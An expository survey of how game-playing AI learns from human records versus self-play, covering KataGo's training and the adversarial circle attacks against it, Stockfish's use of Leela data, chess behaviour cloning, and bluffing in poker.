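| Layers that summarize the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |
| Varying the length of searches | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves | 1.25 times |

If these reductions multiplied, they would cut the computation needed for training by a factor of about nine. The rest of the fiftyfold reduction would then have to come from elsewhere, such as the small early networks. Wu warns that the factors are approximate and could well differ in a full-length run.

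Two of the techniques address the problem that had spoiled AlphaGo's first value network, that a whole game yields only one result. The first gives the network more to learn from each game. At the end, each of the 361 points on the board belongs to Black, to White or to neither, and the final score is the sum of these points plus a fixed bonus for White. Training only on wins and losses gives the network no direct information about which part of the board decided the game. If the network is also trained to predict the owner of each point, its errors show which areas it evaluated wrongly.

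The second is to vary the length of searches. Shorter searches produce more games, and so more results, for the same computation. But a short search hardly changes the network's move probabilities. In the earlier example, 100 simulations raised B only from 5% to about 10%. KataGo therefore made a full search of 600 to 1,000 simulations on a quarter of its turns and a quick one of 100 to 200 on the rest. It recorded only the turns with a full search for training, so that the network still had good searches to imitate.

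Some of the ideas KataGo applied to self-play came from work on recorded games. In supervised training, Facebook's earlier program Darkforest had learned to predict the opponent's reply, and another group had tried ownership and score as targets. A network trained to imitate human players can use these ideas too, so they don't explain why self-play is better than human data.

KataGo also kept some human knowledge of Go, although it used no human games. Its inputs indicate ladders, for example, which AlphaGo Zero took a long time to learn. Wu found that removing all the Go-specific inputs and shortcuts slowed learning substantially.

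By 2019, training a superhuman Go program from scratch took 1.4 GPU-years, about half of what DeepMind had used to clone human moves for the first AlphaGo (50 GPUs for three weeks, or 2.9 GPU-years). GPUs had become much faster, so cloning would have taken fewer GPU-years by then too. But the compute needed for self-play was no longer a good reason to settle for human games if the aim was a strong Go program.

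### How the strongest programs train in 2026

Husna and Müller (2024) call KataGo the strongest open-source Go program derived from AlphaZero. It is still improving through self-play, now run on volunteers' computers. According to KataGo's training page, by November 2026 1,520 people had contributed more than 106 million training games since the public run began in November 2020, and they were adding about 58,000 a day. In August 2026 the project began generating its games with transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer.

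Training on recorded games has also returned, now with games from self-play. The project publishes its self-play data, and in March 2026 it released a strong network that an outside contributor had trained mostly on this data with a new optimizer. In April it added another very strong network, from the same contributor and the company ZhiziGo, and started using it to generate self-play games. A network trained on this archive learns from a fixed set of games, as DeepMind's did with games from KGS. But the moves come from a superhuman program's searches, and once the new network joins the run, its games are added to the archive and can be used to train the next one.

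Recorded games can supply starting positions for self-play as well as moves to imitate. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a network trained for the 9×9 board on self-play games that began from many positions sampled from various datasets. KataGo chose every move after the starting position. The resulting network is much stronger on 9×9 than the networks from KataGo's main run, which rarely get so much practice from such varied starting positions.

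## Go: positions that self-play did not teach

By 2022 KataGo was far stronger than any human player, yet it could lose to an opponent that amateurs could beat. That opponent won by steering games towards a kind of position that rarely came up in self-play and that KataGo's network badly misjudged. AlphaGo Zero had earlier shown a milder version of this problem when it learned ladders surprisingly late.

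### Ladders

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A ladder begins when the attacker reduces a group to one liberty. The defender adds a stone, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. This repeats diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves. The attacker captures the group if the ladder reaches the edge of the board, but if it reaches another of the defender's stones first, the group escapes and the attacker's position is usually badly damaged.

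A person can read a ladder by tracing the diagonal, because each side has only one sensible move at every step. This is harder for the search in AlphaGo Zero and KataGo because each simulation adds only one new position, so reaching the end of a 40-move ladder takes at least 40 simulations that follow the ladder. If 95% of simulations follow it at each step, only about 13% follow it for all 40 moves.

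The search also averages the evaluations of all the positions it has added. Suppose the network wrongly gives the fleeing side a 60% chance of winning in each of the first 40 positions, then correctly gives it 0% in the 41st. The average falls only to 58.5%, and it takes many more simulations to outweigh the early mistakes.

KataGo's training forces some simulations on unlikely moves. Wu had noticed that a good move tried at random could get a bad first evaluation, after which the search stopped exploring it. KataGo therefore gives each such move at least √(2*PN*) simulations, where *P* is the move's probability and *N* is the number of simulations so far. For a 1% move in a search of 1,000 simulations, that is about four. But this minimum applies only to the first move of a line, so it does little to reveal a mistake that shows up 40 moves later.

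The network could instead learn to recognize from the position alone whether a ladder works. This is also difficult, because the outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board, and AlphaGo Zero and the early KataGo used convolutional networks, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that Go programs misread ladders even when they run thousands of simulations per move. KataGo avoids the problem because a separate hand-written routine reads the ladders and passes the results to the network. Wang and colleagues point out that such a repair works only for flaws the developers know about.

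### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for unknown flaws by freezing KataGo and training an attacker against it:

1. The attacker starts with random weights and plays against KataGo. Training uses only the attacker's moves, so it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. When the attacker searches, it uses KataGo's own network to predict the replies. Ordinary self-play would assume that the opponent thinks as the attacker does.
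3. The first opponent is an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the attacker wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger version, and later to versions that search more deeply.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer rules it had trained on. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and trained a new attacker.

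The second attacker won by capturing a large circular group. It also beat the ordinary version of KataGo, without the extra rule:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at a little over 128 simulations per move. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

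Training the attacker took about 2,220 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimated for KataGo. The share is about 10% under a later estimate of KataGo's training computation. The attacker played about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

The attacker ranked around 17 kyu on the KGS server, the level of a novice, but it scored 97.3% against KataGo. Elo ratings don't work here, since that score would put the attacker about 620 points above KataGo. They fail because the results are circular. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. KataGo's rating describes its average results against ordinary opponents, and is a poor guide to its worst results against an opponent looking for a weakness.

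Other strong programs trained by self-play were also vulnerable. Around the same time, Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero. The opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero didn't search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 simulations. Wang and colleagues' attacker also won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but a novice would normally win none of these games. The attacker had also never trained against either program and was still using KataGo's network to predict their replies.

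People can use the same plan without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest bot on KGS, a version of KataGo. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero even when they ran 100,000 simulations per move.

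### Why the circle looked safe

The attack begins with a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that form a large circle. The attacker then slowly surrounds the circle from the outside, while KataGo, far ahead on points, plays elsewhere. By the time its evaluation changes, KataGo can't save the circle, and it loses so many stones that it loses the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyzed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. Until move 189, it could still have saved its circle of stones with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In most of the games it lost, its estimate stayed above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

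David Wu, KataGo's developer, offered an explanation in comments on the blog post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A convolutional network can count a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. At each stone, it adds that stone's liberties to the total arriving from the east and passes the result west. It also passes other totals in the opposite direction. In a line of stones, this counts every liberty once.

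When stones form a circle, totals passed from stone to stone return to where they started and count the same liberties again. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has six liberties, and the network passes totals along for 40 steps. The total in each direction goes round twice and reaches 12, so a stone that adds the two gets 24. A group with 24 liberties is in no danger, but one with six may need defending immediately. To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it had already included, and Wu thinks large circles were too rare in training to make this worth learning. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation.

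Experiments with small changes to the board support Wu's explanation. When Wu broke the circle but left the inner group surrounded, KataGo's error disappeared. Wang and colleagues broke a circle by changing the colour of a single stone, which did not affect who was winning or which groups could survive, and KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. Both tests show that the circle itself causes the error, though they don't show that the network counts in the way Wu describes.

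Wu estimates that fewer than one game in 1,000 contains a large circle that isn't already safe for other reasons. Self-play may also have hidden the mistake when such circles did occur. Both sides use the same network, so if it rates a circle as safe, neither side has much reason to attack or defend it. The circle then usually survives, which appears to confirm the rating.

A stronger network can even be easier to trap. The finished attacker did much worse against one of KataGo's earliest networks than against later ones. Pelrine's analysis of an earlier stage of the attack suggests that this happened because the weak network made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happened to save its stones. Later networks had learned to skip moves they evaluated as unnecessary.

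Deeper search partly makes up for the bad evaluation. Wang and colleagues took ten deciding positions that KataGo had lost with 1,600 simulations, and in eight of them KataGo found a winning move with 500,000. But the attacker adapted to deeper searches by setting longer traps. Against the deepest searches, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, up from 6.4. In five positions from games where KataGo used a million simulations, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

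### Starting self-play from chosen positions

KataGo's developers were already starting some self-play games from chosen positions to teach it positions that self-play otherwise rarely reached. They did the same for its 9×9 network.

An early use was problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a classical collection of very hard Go problems. *Updates and a New Run*, from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, explains that KataGo received only the starting boards, without the moves or evaluations that people believed were best. The aim was to find the best possible score, so the training program adjusted White's bonus points until KataGo rated each position as even, which meant that a mistake of a point or two could decide the game.

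Wu also added many variations of the Flying Dagger, an opening so complicated that a player who misses certain unusual moves falls behind. Other Go programs still play some of these variations badly.

In December 2022 he did the same with circular groups. He spent several hours choosing positions from the attacker's games and adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. About 0.08% of self-play games then started from these positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months, KataGo's evaluations of many circular groups had changed greatly. By May 2023 the original attacker won 5.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and none of 400 when KataGo used search.

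This repair took little compute, but Wang and colleagues overcame it by training their attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired KataGo. The attacker then won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move and 17.5% when it used 100,000. It still captured a circular group of stones, but the circle was now at the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

### New defenses and new attackers

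In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses, each against attackers trained to beat it. The first was KataGo's own training on extra positions, which had continued for another year.

For the second, they alternated between training the defender and training the attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the defender first played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved defender.

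The third defense replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which lets every point on the board exchange information with every other point in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained it from scratch by self-play and estimate that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 simulations. It won two of three games against professionals.

| Defended program | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
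|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Circle | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Circle | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Circle | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Circle, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Circle, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Circle | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack exploits the rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but the rule forbids the recapture and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's inputs mark the moves the rule forbids, and giving up the stones wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule.

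The nine-round defender nearly always beat the attackers it had trained against, but the new attacker found another circle that the defender misjudged. This attacker used 5% as much computation as the defender. The defense still made attacks harder, since the same attacker won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 simulations. But the defender became worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the KataGo network it had started from, a drop of about 115 Elo points.

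The defender has to handle every kind of circle, because an attacker needs only one that works. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, but someone would first have to find a way to produce them with less computation.

Published attacks on KataGo don't appear to have tested any network newer than the one from May 2024, so it's unclear how well its 2026 transformers would resist them. Switching to a transformer probably isn't enough on its own, since the vision transformer was also vulnerable, although KataGo's networks have had far more training than it had.

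KataGo's release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe an experimental option, added in October 2025, that also addresses blind spots in the search. If a user explores a line far enough for KataGo to find a move it had missed, the program reuses that discovery when the user returns to an earlier position. This helps people analyze games, but someone has to guide the program to the missed move first.

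### Too few examples, or the wrong kind of network?

Wu attributes the weakness to both a shortage of large circles in the training games and a network design that makes circles hard to count. The repairs help distinguish the effects of these two causes.

Extra examples of circles quickly helped KataGo, so its convolutional network can learn to judge at least some of them. The vision transformer's losses are evidence against blaming convolutions alone. It trained only on its own games, and it lost 78% of games to an attacker adapted to it and 2.5% to the original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself is a cause, because an agent whose opponent is always equally strong and chooses moves the same way may never explore the positions that expose its errors.

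The rarity of these positions probably explains why KataGo still made the mistake after 57 million games, but it can't easily explain why KataGo kept losing to new circles after more than a year of extra training. To a person, the circles differ only in size, location and what lies inside, and the defense is always to capture the inner group in time. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of circle without learning the general rule for counting liberties around them, so some difficulty in learning that rule is needed to explain the later losses.

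### Would human games have helped?

The few human games with large circles of stones should show how to play them, because a strong player who notices that a circle is in danger will capture it or save it. In self-play, both players are copies of the same network, so if it misjudges the circle, both may fail to respond to the danger.

But such games are very rare. According to Wu, a notable case comes up only every few years in top professional play, and often makes the news. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary of the research on the attack, also says that these positions are rare in human games, but that a simple strategy can produce them reliably. If one game in 1,000 contained a dangerous circle, a collection of a million human games would have 1,000 examples, and KataGo's 57 million self-play games would have 57,000. Wu's estimate is lower than one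 in 1,000, so both figures are upper limits.

The best available test comes from Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, who trained two networks on a million games between strong amateurs on the Go server Tygem. One network was purely convolutional, and the other mixed in transformer layers. They tested both networks on circles, using 24 games from Wang and colleagues' attacker against KataGo, and on ladders, using a collection of human games:

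| Test | Convolutional | With transformer layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack probability | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Mean squared error on circles | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Accuracy on ladders | 59.2% | 80.0% |

The convolutional network evaluated circles very badly despite learning only from human games, with an error of 2.58. On the usual scale, where a win is 1 and a loss is −1, calling every position even would give an error of 1, so the network was often confidently wrong. The mixed network did much better with the same games, though still no better than calling every position even. The convolutional network didn't reliably learn ladders from human games either, even though nearly every strong player can read them.

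These results show that self-play is not the only cause of the weakness. They don't show whether human games are better or worse than self-play for learning about circles, because Ju and colleagues changed the network but kept the same source of games. Finding out would require training two networks of the same design, one on human games and the other on an equal number of self-play games, and then training a new attacker against each.

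## Chess: human databases, self-play and the games of engines

Chess programs have always had plenty of human games to learn from. Developers had good reasons to use those games in the 1990s, when self-play was slow because a program had to search before each move, and repetitive because chess has no dice to vary the games. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine in 2026, now learns from positions evaluated by a different engine that was trained through self-play.

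### Learning chess before AlphaZero

Thrun, in *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* (1995), combined expert games with self-play. His program, NeuroChess, had an evaluation network that used temporal differences to learn from the results of games, as TD-Gammon's did. A second network learned from 120,000 expert games to predict the position two turns later.

The prediction network helped the evaluation network learn which features of a position matter. Suppose a knight attacks a king and a queen at once. The player has to save the king and so loses the queen. An ordinary network would need many examples to learn that the queen's position matters here and the number of weak pawns doesn't. The prediction network links the queen's current position to its loss two turns later, so the evaluation network needs fewer examples.

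NeuroChess won 13% of 2,400 games against GNU-Chess, a free program, when both used the same shallow search. Without the prediction network, it won 10%. In the last 400 games, it won 25% with the network and 12% without it.

For each training game, NeuroChess took a random number of opening moves from a grandmaster game and then played both sides to the end. When most of its training positions came from grandmaster games, it learned a bad habit of moving its queen to the centre of the board in the first few moves. Grandmasters usually do this only when the queen is safe there, so a central queen is correlated with winning in their games. NeuroChess learned to value the central queen without learning when it is safe. The habit disappeared when Thrun increased the share of self-play, but training then took far longer.

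In the late 1990s, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, in *KnightCap*, tried a third source of games. Their program learned while playing people and other programs on an internet chess server. It evaluated positions by adding up weighted features, and at first only the weights for the pieces themselves were above zero. After each game, it adjusted the weights as follows:

1. For each position in the game, take the line that the search considered best for both sides, and find the position at the end of that line.
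2. Adjust the weights by temporal differences, using the scores of these end positions.
3. Ignore any rise in the score that followed an opponent's move KnightCap hadn't predicted, because the opponent may simply have blundered.

KnightCap's rating rose from 1650 to 2150, about the level of a human master, in 308 online games over three days. Another copy started with the same weights and played 600 games against itself. It then scored 11% in 100 games against the copy trained online, which corresponds to a deficit of about 360 Elo points. A copy with the starting weights, rated 500 points lower, would be expected to score about 5%. Self-play therefore probably helped a little, but much less than online play did.

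Baxter and colleagues explain that a program without randomness tends to repeat much the same game when it plays itself. Online players forced KnightCap into positions it misjudged. They also tended to choose opponents of their own strength, so KnightCap faced better players as it improved.

This experiment is stronger evidence against self-play without variety than against self-play in general. Baxter and colleagues mention that Beal and Smith's program learned sensible piece values within 2,000 games of self-play with some random moves. KnightCap's success also depended on its starting weights. When every weight started at the value of a pawn, its rating rose only from about 1250 to 1550 over more than 1,000 online games.

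Using recorded games was much faster than playing new ones. Wiering and colleagues trained a chess evaluation network on the results of 50,000 database games in seven hours on an ordinary PC. They estimated that a self-play game with search would take at least five minutes, so only about 80 would fit in seven hours. They didn't run the self-play version, so their results can't be used to compare the strength of the resulting players.

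Four of the seven networks beat the program's hand-written evaluation function. However, each match lasted only ten games, and the best result was 7–3. If two players are equally strong and never draw, a given player will do at least that well in about one match in six.

Wiering and colleagues also trained networks on recorded games of international draughts. A network trained only on openings couldn't learn that having fewer pieces is bad, because the database had few positions where a player was a piece behind so early. The researchers suggested adding games by worse players, or some self-play.

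### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

AlphaZero applied AlphaGo Zero's training loop to chess with few changes. It predicted the expected result, to allow for draws, and kept updating a single network without testing whether each new version could beat the old one.

According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. The full run took about nine hours, with 5,000 TPUs generating games, or about five TPU-years. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. Stockfish had a fixed one minute per move and only 1 GB of memory for storing positions it had already searched.

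In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report a longer match against Stockfish, with three hours per game and extra time for each move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, for a score of about 57%, or a lead of roughly 50 Elo points. It also won matches that started from common human openings, and another against a version of Stockfish with a strong library of prepared openings.

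These results show that self-play alone can produce a chess program stronger than the best engine of the time, but not that self-play is better than learning from human games, because Stockfish hadn't learned by copying human games. It used hand-written evaluation terms, with weights tuned partly by people and partly by automatic methods. DeepMind did compare the two ways of learning directly in Go.

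Self-play rediscovered much of what a database of human games contains about openings. AlphaZero found and often played each of the 12 most common openings in an online collection of human games.

Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero's method. Volunteers train the engine continuously, according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, one of Leela's later networks, plays at grandmaster level without search. In that paper's small test, BT4 won all five games against a person rated above 2100.

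### How Leela's self-play came to train Stockfish

Stockfish adopted a neural network in August 2020. The network is small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor, which matters because Stockfish evaluates millions of positions per second. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that the network learned from evaluations of millions of positions, each produced by a search of moderate depth. The network thus learned to estimate immediately what an older version of Stockfish had needed a search to find.

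The Leela project had meanwhile published its self-play data under an open license. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (June 2021) announced that Stockfish was using a network trained on this record of Leela's games against itself. Leela's own contributors also train extra networks on the data without generating new games.

The amount of data has grown enormously since then:

| Stockfish version | Training positions | Reported gain over the previous version |
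|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 (2021) | Billions evaluated by Leela and billions by Stockfish | Won four times as many pairs of games as it lost |
| Stockfish 18 (2026) | Over 100 billion with Leela's evaluations | Up to 46 Elo |
| Stockfish 19 (2026) | Hundreds of billions, all re-evaluated by a strong Leela network | Up to 44 Elo |

More data accounts for only part of these gains, because each version also included other improvements. Stockfish 19, for example, has new network inputs that describe pairs of pawns.

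Re-evaluating stored positions improves old data with less compute than playing new games. When a stronger Leela network becomes available, its evaluations can replace those in the archive. Stockfish then trains on the same positions with better evaluations.

Stockfish can be stronger than Leela, the program that supplies its training data, because it searches much faster. Leela's networks are large and slow. Stockfish trains a much smaller network to approximate their evaluations and combines it with a search that can examine more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. Errors in Leela's evaluations can still carry over to Stockfish's network, but search corrects some of them during a game.

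In 2026 Stockfish consistently wins the main engine championships. According to the notes for Stockfish 17, Leela's data is essential for training Stockfish's networks, and Leela is generally considered the strongest engine that runs on graphics processors. The best chess program therefore learns from a stored dataset, but that dataset depends on years of self-play that Leela's volunteers ran.

### Human positions with an engine's answers

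Ruoss and colleagues, who had Stockfish evaluate positions from human games, wanted to know how well a network could play without doing any search of its own. Their main method has three steps:

1. For every legal move in each position, let Stockfish search for 50 milliseconds and give a score *c*, in hundredths of a pawn. Convert this to a chance of winning, 1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.00368*c*</sup>). An advantage of one pawn becomes 59%, and three pawns become 75%.
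2. Divide the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal intervals, and train the network to predict which interval each move falls into.
3. In play, ask the network about every legal move and choose the one with the highest expected value.

A network that predicts the value of positions can choose moves in a similar way, while a network trained to imitate Stockfish plays the move it predicts Stockfish would most likely choose.

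Ruoss and colleagues held tournaments between small networks trained in these three ways. The table gives each network's Elo lead over the clone:

| What the network predicts | Labels from the same number of games | The same number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 492 | 252 |
| Value of the position | 257 | 264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 0 | 0 |

Once each network had 40 million labels, predicting the value of every move worked no better than predicting the value of positions. But the network trained to imitate moves was still about 250 Elo points weaker, which corresponds to an expected score of 19% against the others.

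The likely reason is that the best move alone carries less information. Suppose Stockfish gives one move a 61.0% chance of winning, another 60.9%, and a third 5%. The clone learns that the first move is right and that the other two are equally wrong. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the clone would largely catch up if it could learn from Stockfish's preferences over all the moves. The clone's labels also took a lot of computation, since Stockfish had to evaluate every legal move to find the best one.

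The largest network, with 270 million parameters, was still much weaker than its teacher, Stockfish. Its rating in the main tournament was 2299, while Stockfish, using the same 50 milliseconds per move as in the training data, reached 2711. At those ratings, the network would be expected to score about 9% against Stockfish. Each increase in size also helped less. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but doubling the size again added only 40.

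Training on more accurate Stockfish evaluations didn't seem to help a small network. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long to evaluate each move, the network's accuracy on puzzles changed from 84.0% to 83.3%. This suggests that the network was limited by how much of Stockfish's calculation it could reproduce.

Search also helped the large network during its games. In completely winning positions, the network often gave several moves the same top value and switched between plans without finishing the game. When its five best moves all seemed to have a winning chance above 99%, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to check this and then pick the move. The network still had to reach the winning position by itself, but its ratings might have been lower without this help.

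The same tournament included networks trained by self-play:

| Program | No search, predicting moves | No search, predicting values | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | – | 2299 | – |

Without search, the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on positions from 10 million human games was about 300 points stronger than AlphaZero's value network, even though AlphaZero had trained on 44 million games. Most of the human games were between ordinary players far weaker than AlphaZero, so the quality of the labels evidently made up for the weaker play.

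But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because AlphaZero's network had only a tenth as many parameters and its developers had designed it to work with search. Leela's value network, also trained by self-play, was about 120 points stronger than Ruoss and colleagues' network. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Leela's developers, points out that they were aiming for playing strength, whereas Ruoss and colleagues wanted to test how well a network could learn to imitate a search algorithm. Ruoss and colleagues agree that Leela's newer transformers are stronger than theirs at a similar size and need less computation, because their design is adapted to chess.

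A fairer test would use Stockfish to label equal numbers of human and self-play positions, then train identical networks on each set. Until someone runs this test, the best evidence that labels can matter more than the source of the positions is that a network can play much better than the people whose games it learned from.

The choice of positions can still matter a lot. Common openings recur in human games, and Ruoss and colleagues had removed these repetitions. When they trained a small network on positions in their original proportions, its puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%, although the labels were equally good. Despite its good labels, the 9-million-parameter network was also weaker at Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. Its rating against other programs was 1539 in this variant, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess.

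### Clones that outplay the people they copy

A clone can also become stronger than the players in its training data without help from an engine. Different people make different mistakes, and a clone that always chooses the most popular move can avoid many of them.

Suppose two players reach the same position, where only one move is good. Each finds it 40% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake, always the same one, but different from the other player's. A clone trained equally on both players gives the good move a probability of 40% and each mistake 30%. It will find the good move every time if it always plays the most probable move, but only as often as the players do if it picks moves at random with these probabilities.

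Developers can choose anything between these extremes by adjusting the sampling temperature, τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In this example, the good move has a probability of 40% at a temperature of 1, about 47% at 0.5, and about 90% at 0.1.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a clone can't beat its best teacher at a temperature of 1 if every teacher contributes equally in every position. The clone's expected result is then the average of the teachers' results, which can't be higher than the best of them. At lower temperatures, the clone can beat every teacher if the most popular moves are good enough.

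Researchers trained three networks on records of Lichess games. The records contained only the text of the moves and results, with no picture of the board or explanation of the rules. The first network learned from games by players rated up to 1000, the second from players rated up to 1300, and the third from players rated up to 1500.

At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the most probable move, the first two networks reached ratings of around 1500, though another part of the paper gives about 1450 for the first. The first network was therefore about 450 to 500 points above the best players it had copied, and the second was about 200 points above. The third didn't exceed its limit of 1500.

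These ratings come from games against three levels of Stockfish, all rated above 1500. The networks didn't play the people whose games they learned from, so the size of the first network's advantage is less certain than the rating suggests. But a gain of several hundred points is too large to dismiss as noise from 300 games.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimates, sampling at the low temperature rather than at 1 raised the first network's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. One would expect this if weak players often make reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, with different players blundering in different positions.

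Zhang and colleagues think that the third network failed to improve on its teachers because its training games were less diverse. In positions that appeared more than 100 times, players in the 1500 group agreed on their moves the most, followed by the 1300 group and then the 1000 group. A player rated 1000 may be something like a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but the difference between 1500 and 2000 players may not be just consistency, because the most popular move among 1500 players may be a mistake they share.

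Network size may also explain the result. All three networks were the same size and ended up near 1500, which may have been the highest level that such a network could reach from text alone. Training the same network on players rated up to 2000 would help to test this. If it became much stronger than 1500, its size couldn't explain the earlier result. The measurements of diversity also cover only common positions, mainly in the opening, because most later positions appear only once. In those positions, the network can't learn which move most players chose, and has to generalize from what people did in similar positions.

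Averaging makes a clone more reliable, but it doesn't teach the clone good moves that almost nobody plays. Zhang and colleagues report no evidence that a clone can find solutions that human experts couldn't. A network trained on Stockfish's labels can learn moves that all the human players missed, and an agent can discover such moves itself through self-play.

### When the goal is to play like a person

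McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced the original Maia networks in 2020 to predict human moves. According to Ruoss and colleagues, the networks learned by imitating the moves in 12 million human games. Each network learned from players within a range of 100 rating points, such as 1100 to 1200 or 1900 to 2000.

If 30% of players at a certain level fall for a trap, Maia should give the losing move a probability of 30%. A network trained on Leela's self-play would give it a probability close to zero if Leela's search easily finds the refutation. Self-play provides no data on how tempting a bad move is to people.

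Weakening a self-taught engine doesn't make it play like a weaker human. Raising the sampling temperature produces more bad moves, but they depend on the engine's own uncertainty, not on which mistakes tempt people. An early version of the engine is also weaker, but it may not have learned things that human beginners know. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, played strong Go before it learned to handle ladders properly.

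Before training, KnightCap was rated 1650 but played very differently from a person with that rating. Its search kept it from making short-term tactical errors, but it evaluated positions only by the value of the pieces. People at that level make more tactical mistakes but know more about where the pieces belong.

The best sampling temperature also depends on the goal. Maia should choose the most probable move when guessing a person's next move, but it should sample from its probabilities to play a whole game like a typical person, because a player who always chose the most popular move would make fewer mistakes than individual people do. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such a player could be several hundred rating points stronger than the people it is meant to imitate.

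## Poker and Stratego: learning when information is hidden

The best move in chess stays good even if the opponent expects it, but a poker player who always bets good cards and checks bad ones reveals which they hold. Good poker players therefore mix their moves at particular rates, and this makes recorded games harder to copy and simple self-play less stable.

A small betting game shows why. The pot holds two chips. Player A gets a winning or a losing hand with equal probability, and only A can see which. A can bet one chip or check. If A checks, both players show their hands and the better hand wins the pot. If A bets, player B can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the chip, and then both players show their hands.

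A should always bet a winning hand. Betting a losing hand is a bluff, which gains two chips if B folds and loses one if B calls. If A never bluffs, B can hold A to an average of 1 chip per hand by folding to every bet. B can do the same by calling every bet if A always bluffs. In equilibrium, A bluffs with a third of losing hands, B calls two thirds of bets, and A averages 1⅓ chips per hand.

A bluff is worth less when the player bluffs often, because opponents come to expect it, as Zewe points out in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026). A move's value even depends on what the player would have done with other cards, as Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). For example, an opponent's reply to a bet depends on how often the player bets with winning hands and how often with losing ones.

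One recorded hand shows whether A bluffed that time, but it is very little evidence of how often A bluffs. Even after 100 losing hands, an estimate of that rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. In real poker, the same cards and betting may come up only once, so a clone has to estimate the rate from similar situations.

A poker clone that always played its most probable move would never bluff, and it would lose a third of a chip per hand to an opponent who noticed. The same approach made some chess clones stronger than the players they imitated.

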